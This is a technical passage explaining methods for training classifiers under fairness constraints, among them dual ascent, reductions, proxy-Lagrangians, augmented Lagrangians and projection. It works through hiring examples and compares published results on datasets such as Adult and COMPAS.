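Once λ is known, the Lagrangian is an ordinary penalized objective, so one could skip the constraint and choose a penalty weight directly. With a convex loss and a convex surrogate, this loses nothing in principle, because every tolerance has a matching penalty weight and every penalty weight gives the solution for some tolerance. In the example, a weight of 0.2 gives 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 3.35, the same solution as under a limit of 3.35.

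The practical difference is that a limit keeps its meaning when the data change. Suppose the objective is the total loss, as in many programs, and the employer doubles the training data. Both curvatures double, and the old penalty of 0.274 now yields 4.5 instead of 2. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, make the same point about multiple goals. Penalty weights interact, whereas a requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing whether the model has one such requirement or a hundred. (Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model selects.)

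For non-convex problems, a fixed penalty may be unable to reach the best solution. Suppose only three classifiers are available, and all their gaps favour the same group.

| Classifier | Error | Selection-rate gap | Error + 0.2 × gap | Error + 0.3 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30 points | 16 | 19 |
| B | 17% | 10 points | 19 | 20 |
| C (constant) | 18% | 0 points | 18 | 18 |

If the limit is 10 points, B is the best single classifier. But B beats A only when the penalty weight is at least 0.35, and beats C only when the weight is at most 0.1, so B is not the best choice at any weight. As the weight rises past 0.267, the best choice changes from A to C.

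Choosing at random between A and C does better than B. If the employer uses A for a randomly chosen third of the applicants and C for the rest, the expected gap is 10 points and the expected error is 15.3%. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives a continuous version of the problem. The loss is strictly concave over a rectangle, so for any multipliers the Lagrangian is lowest at a corner. Adjusting the multipliers only moves the solution from one corner to another, and every corner violates the constraints.

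### Dual ascent, step by step

In the quadratic example, a line of algebra gave the multiplier. For a real logistic regression there is no such formula, and dual ascent finds the multiplier by repeated fitting:

1. Start with λ = 0, which gives the unconstrained classifier.
2. Fit the weights that minimize the Lagrangian at the current λ.
3. Measure the violation of the limit.
4. Add the violation times a step size to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to 0.
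5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the violation is close to zero, or when the limit holds and λ is 0.

The table follows the two-coefficient example with two step sizes.

| Fit | λ, step 0.04 | 3w₁ + 4w₂ | λ, step 0.12 | 3w₁ + 4w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.35 | 0.6 | −3.95 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 2.36 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 2.10 | 0.6 | −3.95 |

The multiplier converges to 0.274 with a step size of 0.04, but alternates between 0 and 0.6 indefinitely with a step size of 0.12. Each unit of λ lowers the left side of the constraint by 18.25, so an update with the smaller step corrects 73% of the remaining violation, while one with the larger step makes 219% of the needed correction. Any step size above 2/18.25, or about 0.11, overshoots by more than the original error.

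Two fits are enough to estimate the figure of 18.25, which is not known in advance. Here the left side fell by 3.65 when λ rose by 0.2, a rate of 3.65/0.2 = 18.25. A step size of 1/18.25 would have reached the answer in one update. The logistic regression loss is not exactly quadratic, so the estimate would need updating after each fit.

Averaging the weights also deals with the oscillation. The weights alternate between (1, 1) and (0.55, −1.4), and their average, (0.775, −0.2), satisfies the constraint with an extra loss of 0.82. That is worse than 0.685 but usable, and smaller steps bring it closer to 0.685. Averaging depends on convexity. Without it, the average can violate the constraint, as in the earlier example where two classifiers with equal selection rates averaged to one with a ratio of 0. For non-convex limits, one can instead keep the separate classifiers and choose among them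 at random.

With a single limit, one can also search for λ directly, because raising λ never increases the violation. Suppose w is best at λ and w′ is best at a larger value λ′. Then

ℓ(w) + λv(w) ≤ ℓ(w′) + λv(w′) and ℓ(w′) + λ′v(w′) ≤ ℓ(w) + λ′v(w)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling terms gives (λ′ − λ)(v(w′) − v(w)) ≤ 0, so v(w′) is no greater than v(w) when λ′ > λ. An engineer can therefore double λ until the limit holds and then repeatedly halve the interval, without choosing a step size. The argument requires each fit to find the global minimum, but it does not require convexity.

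### Reducing the problem to reweighted fits

Because the actual selection rates have no useful gradient, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the fitting step into a classification problem in which mistakes have different weights. Its constraint keeps each group's selection rate within a tolerance of the overall rate, so each group has an upper and a lower limit, each with its own multiplier.

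Solving the constrained problem can be described as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier to minimize the Lagrangian, and the other chooses multipliers to maximize it. The solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Selecting someone with a negative label starts with a penalty of 1, as does rejecting someone with a positive label. The multipliers raise the penalty for selecting anyone from the over-selected group and lower it for the other group. These adjustments, weighted by group size, add up to zero. If 70% of the applicants are men and the penalty for selecting a man rises by 0.15, the penalty for selecting a woman falls by 0.7 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.35. In the next fit, each person's label is the decision with the lower penalty, and their weight is the difference between the penalties for selecting and rejecting them.

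| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of selecting | Label in next fit | Weight in next fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, positive label | 1 | 0.15 | positive | 0.85 |
| Man, negative label | 0 | 1.15 | negative | 1.15 |
| Woman, positive label | 1 | −0.35 | positive | 1.35 |
| Woman, negative label | 0 | 0.65 | negative | 0.65 |

Any logistic regression program that accepts weights can run this fit. If the discount for women exceeds 1, selecting a woman with a negative label carries a smaller penalty than rejecting her, so the method changes her label to positive.

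The multipliers all start equal, so the two for each group cancel out and the first fit is the same as without constraints. After each fit, the algorithm counts the selections and adds each limit's violation, times a step size, to a running total. It then sets the multipliers in proportion to the exponentials of these totals, scaled so that their sum stays below a cap B. This rule, called exponentiated gradient, quickly shifts weight to the most violated limit. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν.

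The cap B affects how strictly the limits hold. Sampling error aside, Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that no limit is exceeded by more than (1 + 2ν)/B, which is a little over 10 percentage points when B = 10 and about one when B = 100. However, the maximum number of rounds grows with the square of B.

They also assume that each fit finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but logistic regression minimizes weighted log loss instead. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) shows that if each fit is within τ of the best, the guarantee weakens by τ. For a logistic fit, nobody knows τ in advance, so it is still necessary to count the final selections.

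The algorithm returns a randomized classifier, a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, it draws one of them at random and uses its decision. The mixture can achieve the 15.3% error in the three-classifier example, which no single classifier within the limit can match. However, two applicants with identical features may get different decisions, as may one person who applies twice. Cotter and colleagues note that this is often unacceptable in real-world applications.

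Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a grid search that returns a single model. With two groups, the increase in the penalty for one determines the decrease for the other, so the engineer varies only one number. The engineer runs one reweighted fit for each value in a range and picks the classifier with the preferred combination of error and gap. The grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the randomized version on test data. It becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Four groups need a three-dimensional grid for selection rates and a six-dimensional one for equality of odds.

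For an employer with two groups and one limit, the grid search is the easiest of these methods to adopt because it needs only existing software and produces an ordinary classifier. In their published tests, Agarwal and colleagues included the sensitive attribute among the features to allow a fair comparison with a competing method that needs it. Their method needs the attribute only in training, so an employer need not do the same.

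Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the algorithm to more than two classes and to several kinds of constraint at once. They tested three versions using logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. One version limits differences in selection rates, one limits violations of equality of odds, and one limits both. On Adult, limiting only selection-rate differences increased differences in error rates relative to the unconstrained model. The combined version reduced all three of their disparity measures on all three datasets, but a version aimed at one kind of disparity generally reduced that kind further. The two requirements conflict when base rates differ between groups, so the combined version needs some tolerance, which they set at 0.05.

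### Different functions for the coefficients and the multiplier

The proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan is an alternative to reweighting for handling the true selection rates, and it suits models trained by gradient steps. Updating the coefficients requires the gradient of the constraint, but updating the multiplier requires only its value, which comes from counting the people above the boundary. They therefore use a surrogate for the coefficients and the true rates for the multiplier. If too few women are above the boundary, the multiplier on the surrogate keeps rising until the count is right, whatever the surrogate's value.

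The method weights the loss as well as the constraints and makes all the weights add up to 1, so a persistent violation shifts weight from the loss to the constraints. The surrogate must be an upper bound on the true violation.

Their test on Adult shows how much accuracy a model can lose when the surrogate also sets the multiplier. They trained linear models with the hinge loss, which like the log loss penalizes scores on the wrong side of the boundary. They required that, among people with a positive label, the selection rates for women, men, Black people and white people each be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that the unconstrained model selected too rarely.

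| Method | Test error | Women's rate ÷ overall | Black people's rate ÷ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both, 100 models | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both, 3 models | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, 100 models | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, 3 models | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The surrogate overstated the violation, so the ordinary Lagrangian reduced disparity more than required and lost one to two points of accuracy. The proxy version ended almost exactly at the limit, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its small shortfalls arose on test data, since the three-model version met all the limits in training. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) addresses such shortfalls by setting the multiplier on validation data while fitting the coefficients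 on training data.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the result of this experiment. Cotter and colleagues prove that a randomized classifier nearly satisfies the true limits, but they compare its loss only with that of classifiers that satisfy the stricter surrogate limits. The proof also assumes either a convex loss with convex surrogates or a fitting step that always finds near-optimal solutions.

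Cotter and colleagues reduce 100 models to three with a separate calculation. They save the 100 models during training and record each one's loss and constraint violations. A linear program then finds the mixing probabilities that minimize the average loss while keeping each average violation within its limit. The best mixture needs at most one more model than there are limits, so a single limit requires at most two, as in the lottery between A and C.

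In their introduction, Cotter and colleagues give a constraint that they call a version of the 80% rule, but it requires 80% of all positive decisions to go to the minority group. In the hiring example, 204 of the 255 selected applicants would have to be women. The four-fifths rule in the employment guidelines compares selection rates, so each group's count of positive decisions has to be divided by the group's size.

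The other caution comes from the longer paper, where Cotter and colleagues report that limits on differences usually work better than limits on ratios. A ratio limit allows a larger gap as the overall selection rate rises. An 80% limit allows a gap of 6 percentage points if the classifier selects 30% of the men and 12 points if it selects 60%. Training can then partly satisfy the constraint by selecting more people overall, which doesn't help an employer with a fixed number of places.

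### SearchFair's binary search

Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, also fits with a surrogate but measures true selection rates. It handles a single gap between two groups and replaces the multiplier updates with a binary search over λ. The objective is the loss plus λ times a convex surrogate for the signed gap, plus a small regularization term. The method deliberately omits the absolute value so that raising λ shifts selection away from the group that the unconstrained classifier favours, until the other group has the higher selection rate.

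Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ under certain technical conditions, mainly that the objective is strongly convex, which the regularization term ensures, and that a negligible number of people fall exactly on the decision boundary. If the gap favours men at one λ and women at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. The search usually starts from λ = 0 and λ = 1. Each round fits a classifier at the midpoint, counts the men and women selected, and keeps the half of the interval where the gap favours opposite groups at the two ends. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

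Even a crude surrogate, such as one of Wu, Zhang and Wu's loose bounds, is therefore good enough. Across six datasets and ten repetitions, SearchFair always came very close to a zero gap, and only the method of Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan matched it.

The theorem applies to the whole population, while in a sample the gap changes in small jumps. It also does not guarantee accuracy, since even a constant classifier has a zero gap. Because the search measures one quantity and penalizes another, the true gap need not fall steadily as λ rises. There may be several zero-gap classifiers, and the search may not find the most accurate one.

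### Augmented Lagrangians

The randomized methods keep several classifiers because no single penalty weight may lead to the best one. An augmented Lagrangian adds a second penalty, on the square of the violation. When a limit is binding or exceeded, the objective becomes

ℓ(w) + λ·v(w) + α·v(w)²

In the three-classifier example, let v be the number of points by which the gap exceeds 10, or zero if it doesn't. With λ = 0 and α = 0.02, A scores 10 + 0.02 × 20² = 18, B scores 17 and C scores 18. B now has the lowest score, which no linear penalty could achieve.

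The squared penalty also stabilizes the multiplier λ. The standard update adds 2α times the violation to λ. In the two-coefficient example with α = 1, λ goes from 0 to 0.267 and then to 0.274, and it does not oscillate for any positive α. However, each fit is harder because a large α makes the objective very steep in some directions and the software must accept a custom penalty.

In *AL-COLE* (2025), Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro apply the method to machine learning. Under conditions that include a continuous model and continuous losses, they prove that the augmented problem has the same optimal value as the original, even when the original is not convex. They also show that successive classifiers approach a solution that satisfies the limits, so one can keep only the last classifier. Selection rates are not continuous, so an employer would still need a continuous surrogate for them.

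Their experiment on COMPAS compared the augmented method with the plain Lagrangian, using the same settings. The plain method's multipliers kept oscillating, while the augmented method's settled. The augmented method's final classifier was slightly more accurate than the plain method's and satisfied its constraints better. Choosing at random among the plain method's classifiers gave similar accuracy and fairness, but required storing and running them all.

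The constraints in this experiment require the prediction to stay almost the same when someone's protected features, such as gender, change and everything else stays fixed. The share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. This requirement has little to do with disparate impact, because a classifier that never sees gender would score a perfect 0% on this test and could still select one sex twice as often as the other. The experiment is evidence that the solver is stable, but it doesn't show how the method handles selection rates.

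### Solvers for large models

Logistic regression with a covariance limit is a convex problem, and the methods above solve it reliably. Neural network training is generally not convex, and it usually uses small random batches, so both the loss and the constraint violation are noisy estimates. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) reviewed the algorithms for this setting and found none with a convergence guarantee that fully covers it. Most of the algorithms assume constraints without noise, and only three of the rest allow inequality constraints.

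In one test, four algorithms used census data from Oklahoma to predict whether 17,917 people earned more than $50,000. The two augmented Lagrangian methods gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. In a second test, with five marital-status groups in Virginia, a fixed penalty performed about as well as the constrained solvers, but only after considerable tuning. Its results were more sensitive to the penalty weight than the constrained solvers' results were to their settings.

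The benchmark limits the difference between the groups' average losses, because losses change smoothly, and reports selection rates afterwards. In the Oklahoma test, the switching subgradient method met the loss limit best but left a selection-rate gap of about 21 points on test data, compared with 20 for the unconstrained network. The augmented method with the smaller gap reduced it to 12 points, while its error rose from 20.9% to 24.4%. Equal average losses mean that the network fits both groups equally well, but it can still select them at very different rates if 31% of white people and 21% of everyone else in the data have high incomes.

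## Solving the constrained problem by projection

Projection finds the point within the limit that is nearest to the engineer's current point, instead of searching for a multiplier. The result depends on what the points represent and on the distance measure. In work on fair classification, a point may be a set of coefficients, the features of the people in the training data, or the probabilities that a fitted model gives them. All of these methods are called projection, but not all of them return a logistic regression.

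### Projecting the coefficients

Take a limit on a linear function of the coefficients, a·w ≤ b, where a·w stands for a₁w₁ + … + a_d w_d. The covariance limit has this form, with aⱼ = kⱼ and b = c. Suppose w exceeds the limit. Moving w at right angles to a leaves a·w unchanged and only adds distance, so the shortest route runs along a. The nearest allowed point is v = w − t·a for some number t, and setting a·v = b gives t:

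v = w − [(a·w − b) / (a·a)] · a

The projection doesn't change coefficients that already satisfy the limit. If the covariance is below −c, the same formula applies with b = −c. The covariance doesn't depend on the intercept, so the projection doesn't change the intercept either.

In the two-coefficient example, the unconstrained optimum is (1, 1), where 3w₁ + 4w₂ is 7, which exceeds the limit of 2 by 5. With a = (3, 4), a·a is 25, so the projection subtracts 5/25 = 0.2 times a, which gives (0.4, 0.2). This point satisfies the limit, but its extra loss is 1.04, compared with 0.685 at the constrained optimum. The projection loses more accuracy than necessary because it lowers w₁, the coefficient to which the loss is more sensitive, by 0.6 instead of 0.21.

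Projected gradient descent corrects this by alternating two moves:

1. Take a gradient step, which lowers the loss and may break the limit.
2. If the new coefficients exceed the limit, project them back onto it.
3. Repeat until the coefficients stop changing.

At (0.4, 0.2) the gradient is (−2.4, −0.8). A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.64, 0.28), where 3w₁ + 4w₂ is 3.04. The projection then moves the coefficients to (0.515, 0.114), where the extra loss is 0.863. Each further round roughly halves the distance between the extra loss and 0.685, and after five rounds the extra loss is 0.696.

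The step size needs some care, as in dual ascent. For the average log loss, a step of 4 divided by the average squared length of the feature vectors, counting the intercept as a feature equal to 1, is always small enough. With 30 standardized features, that is 4/31, or about 0.13. The projection adds almost nothing to the running time, because a gradient step goes through all the data while the projection uses only the kⱼ, which the engineer has already calculated.

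Because the problem is convex, projected gradient descent and Lagrange multipliers should reach the same classifier, but they did not in the experiments of *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021). Projected gradient descent produced accurate classifiers with small coefficients, which satisfied the covariance limit but usually failed to balance the groups' selection rates. The paper's explanation is the shrinking described earlier, which lowers the covariance without changing any decision. The log loss discourages this shrinking, so if the coefficients are too small, the runs probably stopped before reaching the optimum. This is easy to check because the gradient of the loss at the constrained optimum is an exact multiple of a. In the example, the gradient is (−0.82, −1.10), or −0.274 times (3, 4).

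### Measuring distance by the loss

The straight-line projection depends on the units of the features. Suppose the engineer halves the values of the first feature, so that its coefficient doubles to 2 and its curvature drops from 4 to 1. The constraint becomes 1.5w₁ + 4w₂ ≤ 2. Because both curvatures are now 1, the nearest point that satisfies the constraint is also the one with the lowest loss, so one projection gives the exact constrained optimum.

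One can get the same result in any units by measuring distance with the loss itself. Let w* be the unconstrained optimum and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. Near w*, the extra loss is approximately

½ (w − w*)′H(w − w*)

The constrained optimum is the point within the limit where this quantity is smallest, so it is approximately a projection of w* in the metric of the curvature. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero gives H(w − w*) + λa = 0, and hence

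w = w* − λH⁻¹a

Let e = a·w* − b be the amount by which the unconstrained classifier exceeds the limit. Multiplying both sides by a and requiring a·w = b gives λ = e/(a′H⁻¹a). Putting this back into the extra loss gives

extra loss ≈ e² / (2a′H⁻¹a)

In the example, a′H⁻¹a is 3²/4 + 4²/1 = 18.25, which is also the rate at which the left side of the constraint fell as λ rose. With e = 5, the extra loss is 25/36.5 = 0.685.

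The extra loss grows with the square of the excess, so removing half of the covariance adds only about a quarter as much log loss as removing all of it. The denominator is large when some feature differs a lot between the groups but has little effect on the loss. The constraint then adds little loss, because the solver can remove most of the disparity by changing that feature's weight.

For a logistic regression without a penalty, an engineer can calculate how much the constraint will raise the log loss before fitting the constrained model. Statistical software estimates the uncertainty of the coefficients from the inverse of the curvature matrix of the total log loss, and the same matrix gives a standard error for a·w. To get the increase in total log loss, the engineer divides e by this standard error, squares the result and halves it. If the covariance is six standard errors above the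 limit, the total log loss rises by about 18, or 0.0018 per person with 10,000 people.

The formula is approximate for logistic regression because the curvature depends on pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which changes as the coefficients move. When the excess is large, the engineer can recalculate H at the new point and project again. With squared-error loss, the curvature is constant and the formula is exact. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses the same first-order conditions to derive a closed-form solution for linear regression under demographic parity. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups or, for a regression, equal average predictions.

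### Projecting the data

At zero tolerance, the covariance constraint requires k·w = 0, so the coefficient vector w must be perpendicular to k. Since kⱼ is q(1 − q) times uⱼ, the difference between the two groups' averages of feature j, w must also be perpendicular to u. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* that for a linear model one can build this requirement into the features and then train as usual.

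Their own constraint is equality of opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among people with positive labels, so they calculate u from the positively labelled members of each group. To equalise overall selection rates, the averages have to include everyone in each group. Kleindessner, Donini, Russell and Zafar (2023) use this version in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. They compress the features into fewer dimensions while making the group averages equal.

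For two groups, the preprocessing takes four steps:

1. For each feature, calculate uⱼ, the men's average minus the women's.
2. Find the feature i for which the difference is largest in absolute value.
3. Replace every other feature xⱼ with xⱼ − xᵢ·(uⱼ/uᵢ), and drop xᵢ.
4. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the new features.

Step 3 comes from solving w·u = 0 for wᵢ and substituting the result into the score. The formula printed in Donini and colleagues' paper inverts the ratio to uᵢ/uⱼ, although the preceding line of algebra is correct. If u is (3, 4), the correct new feature is x₁ − 0.75x₂, and its average differs between the groups by 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. With the inverted ratio, the difference would be 3 − (4/3) × 4 ≈ −2.33.

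Without a penalty on the coefficients, this preprocessing gives the same classifier as the constrained fit. The new features can produce exactly the scores that the old features produce when w·u = 0, so both fits minimize the same loss over the same set of scores. In the two-coefficient example with the limit lowered from 2 to 0, both give (0.712, −0.534). Classifying an applicant doesn't require knowing their sex either, because the transformation uses only their features and u, which is computed from the training data.

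The same algebra works for a positive tolerance. If the unconstrained covariance is above c, the best constrained classifier has a covariance of exactly c, so wᵢ = (c − Σ wⱼkⱼ)/kᵢ, where the sum leaves out feature i. This adds the term (c/kᵢ)·xᵢ to the score. The term has no unknown coefficient, and logistic regression software usually accepts it as an "offset". With c = 2, the offset is 0.5x₂ and the fit gives (0.795, −0.096), the same optimum as the multiplier method.

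The results may no longer match if the loss includes a ridge penalty, which is a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients. Scikit-learn and some other programs apply one by default. Dropping a feature also drops its coefficient from the penalty, so the answer depends on which feature the engineer removes. The table shows the results of adding ½(w₁² + w₂²) to the example's loss at a limit of 0, all converted back to the original features.

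| Fit with a ridge penalty | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fit on the original features | 0.531 | −0.398 |
| Ordinary fit after dropping feature 2 | 0.584 | −0.438 |
| Ordinary fit after dropping feature 1 | 0.634 | −0.476 |
| Ordinary fit after orthogonal projection | 0.531 | −0.398 |

The orthogonal projection in the last row keeps all the features and subtracts from each person's feature vector its component along u:

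x̃ = x − [(u·x)/(u·u)] · u

Any part of the coefficient vector that lies along u now adds to the penalty without changing a score, so the fit sets it to zero. The rest of the vector has the same penalty as in the constrained problem. Donini and colleagues prove this equivalence for support vector machines, and the argument also applies to logistic regression. An engineer who standardizes the features should do so before the projection, because rescaling afterwards changes the penalty. The groups' averages would still be equal, but the classifier would differ from the constrained fit. The equivalence does not hold for a lasso penalty, the sum of absolute values.

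Each group beyond the first adds one direction to remove. With four racial groups, the engineer subtracts the first group's averages from those of each of the other three and removes the three resulting directions. Removing them one after another can fail, because removing the second may put back some of the first. The engineer can prevent this by making the directions perpendicular to one another beforehand, which is a standard operation in linear algebra software.

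Kleindessner and colleagues handle several attributes the same way. With five racial groups and two sexes, they remove four directions for race and one for sex. This doesn't equalize the averages of Black women and white men, for example. That would require treating every combination of race and sex as its own group, which makes ten groups and means removing nine directions. A dataset with twelve features would then have only three dimensions left for prediction.

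Data projection equalizes the groups' average features, which in general guarantees equal mean scores only for linear models. A decision tree can still use other differences between the groups, such as their spread. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that no model can predict group membership from the projected data when both groups' features follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix and the sample is unlimited. Even for linear models, equal mean scores do not ensure equal selection rates.

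In Donini and colleagues' experiments with linear support vector machines, the results varied by dataset. On the Adult dataset, their preprocessing reduced the gap in selection rates among positively labelled people from 10 points to 1, while accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. On a survey of drug use with 1,885 respondents, the gap fell from 25 points to 10, and accuracy stayed at 79%.

To allow some disparity, Kleindessner and colleagues also compress the features in the ordinary way, without equalizing the group averages. They multiply the result by a number λ between 0 and 1 (not a Lagrange multiplier) and append it to the fair version. Unlike the offset, this approach relies on a penalty that discourages large coefficients. Without one, logistic regression can cancel a λ of 0.01 by making the coefficients on the appended features 100 times larger, and the disparity can return.

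### Projecting the probabilities

An employer that does not want to retrain a fitted model can use information projection to adjust the model's output instead. This method replaces the model's probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy the parity limit, using a measure of distance between probability distributions.

Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, measure the distance by cross-entropy, the average log loss that the new probabilities would incur if the old ones were correct. Their limit requires each group's average probability to be within ε of the overall average. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives a separate equation for each person. If r is the old probability, the new one, r′, solves

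r/r′ − (1 − r)/(1 − r′) = μ

and therefore

r′ = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ)

A positive μ lowers the probability, a negative μ raises it, and a μ of zero leaves it unchanged. When 30% of the applicants are women and the model favours men, μ is λ(1 − h/0.3), where h is the probability that the applicant is a woman and λ is a multiplier that is the same for everyone. If the employer knows each applicant's sex, h is 0 for men and 1 for women. With λ = 0.3, every man then has μ = 0.3 and every woman has μ = −0.7.

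Reversing the two distributions in the distance measure gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) projection, which is more traditional. For two classes, its solution is even simpler because it subtracts μ from the logistic regression score. When sex is known, the KL projection therefore gives men and women different intercepts. The table compares the two adjustments.

| Old probability | Man, cross-entropy | Man, KL | Woman, cross-entropy | Woman, KL |
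|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Both adjustments preserve the ranking within each sex, but they treat a man and a woman with the same features differently. For cases where the employer doesn't know an applicant's sex or may not use it, Wei and colleagues estimate h from the other features with a second classifier. An applicant whose features suggest a 50% chance of being a woman would have μ = −0.2. The applicant's recorded sex no longer affects the decision, but the formula includes an explicit estimate of it, which may be harder to defend in court than a constraint that operates only during training.

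Finding λ is easy because there is only one multiplier per group, however many features the model has. The tolerance ε adds a penalty of ε times the sum of the multipliers' absolute values, which keeps a multiplier at zero if its group is already within the limit. Wei and colleagues' method needed one fit of the underlying model, while Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method needed nearly 30 on average.

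*Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to more than two classes and to other distance measures. A 2020 theorem had shown that the closest fair model multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the constraints, but it assumed that the data distribution was known exactly. Alghamdi and colleagues prove that a version calculated from a sample has a unique solution, which their algorithm approaches exponentially fast. They timed it on 1.4 million records from Brazil's national school exam, using gradient-boosted trees and a limit on error-rate differences. The reductions method took 224 minutes, and the KL projection took 11.6 minutes including the time to fit the trees. The projection step alone took 1.6 minutes with parallel processing and 25 minutes without it.

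If the original model's probabilities are correct, the cross-entropy projection gives the lowest log loss that any model can achieve within the limit. Wei and colleagues warn that if those probabilities are poorly calibrated, the projected ones may miss the fairness target. If the original model is a logistic regression that omits an important interaction, its errors will carry over to the projected probabilities.

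The limit also applies to average probabilities, so choosing a cut-off afterwards can make the selection rates unequal again. On the Adult dataset, some competing methods reached smaller selection-rate gaps than Wei and colleagues' method could. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) avoids this problem for regression models by using a stricter definition of fairness, which requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute, so that every cut-off gives equal selection rates.

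An employer who needs an ordinary logistic regression can use Wei and colleagues' preprocessing version. Each person appears twice in a new training set, once with a positive label and weight r′ and once with a negative label and weight 1 − r′. A standard weighted fit to this set approximates the projected probabilities without needing anyone's sex. The fit matches the overall average of r′, but it need not match the women's average unless sex is one of the features, so part of the gap can return.

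*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) instead applies the KL projection to the weights of the training examples in boosting, which builds a classifier from a series of simple ones and reweights the examples after each. The projection multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

In *Demographic Parity*, Loukas and Chung (2023) project the joint distribution of labels, sensitive attributes and other features by repeatedly rescaling the data until labels are independent of the sensitive attributes. In the hiring example, 280 of the 700 men and 30 of the 300 women have positive labels, so the first rescaling multiplies the weight of each positively labelled man by 0.775 and each positively labelled woman by 3.1. Later steps restore the original relationship between the other features and the labels.

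Because of that restoration, the method has no effect on a classifier that doesn't use sex as a feature. A logistic regression on the remaining features depends only on how those features relate to the labels, and the projection preserves that relationship, so the fit would return the original coefficients and the original gap. The method can change only classifiers that use the sensitive attribute, such as the one Loukas and Chung derive directly from the projected distribution.

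*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) combines projection with training. At each step, it calculates the nearest fair probabilities to the model's current ones, using about ten rounds of optimization, and adds the distance between them to the loss. The paper compares this projection penalty with a direct penalty on the disparity, using neural networks that did not receive the sensitive attributes as inputs. For demographic parity, the projection penalty gave the better trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. For predictive parity, which compares how often selected people in each group turn out to have positive labels, it usually made both fairness and predictive performance worse.

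Buyl and colleagues' plots of the gradients suggest why projection succeeds with demographic parity. The direct penalty pushes every probability in a group up or down equally, whereas the strength of projection's push depends on each person's current probability.

### Projection compared with multipliers

For unpenalized logistic regression with a covariance limit, projected gradient descent, data projection with an offset, and Lagrange multipliers all give the same classifier, but they differ in how much work they require and how well they handle other constraints.

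| | Projecting coefficients | Projecting data | Projecting probabilities | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact once the steps converge | Exact in one fit | Depends on the original model | Exact once the multiplier converges |
| Work per tolerance | One gradient run | One ordinary fit | A small search, no refitting | Several fits |
| Several limits | Needs an extra solver | Simple at zero tolerance | One multiplier per group | One multiplier per limit |
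| Non-linear surrogates | No general formula | Not possible | Average probability only | Possible |
| Partial tolerance | Yes | Yes, with an offset | Yes | Yes |

When there are several limits, the nearest point that satisfies all of them has no simple formula. Projecting onto each limit in turn can give a different point. Suppose the limits are w₁ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 and the starting point is (1, 2). Projecting onto the first limit gives (0, 2), and projecting that onto the second gives (−1, 1), but the nearest allowed point is (−0.5, 0.5). Solving a small quadratic program gives the nearest point.

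Data projection has a related difficulty at positive tolerances, because an offset forces the covariance to equal the tolerance. The engineer therefore has to know in advance which limits the best classifier will reach. The unconstrained covariance is enough to determine this for two groups, but with five groups the engineer may have to try many combinations. The multiplier method, by contrast, drops inactive limits automatically.

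The strongest reason to prefer multipliers to projection is that they handle non-linear surrogates more easily. Limiting a scaled sigmoid restricts the coefficients to a curved, non-convex region, where the nearest point has no formula and may not be unique. Multipliers need only the surrogate's value and gradient. With the unscaled sigmoid, however, the constraint limits average probabilities. This limit is non-convex in the coefficients but linear in the probabilities, so information projection can solve the problem exactly, although the adjusted probabilities generally no longer come from a logistic regression on the original features.

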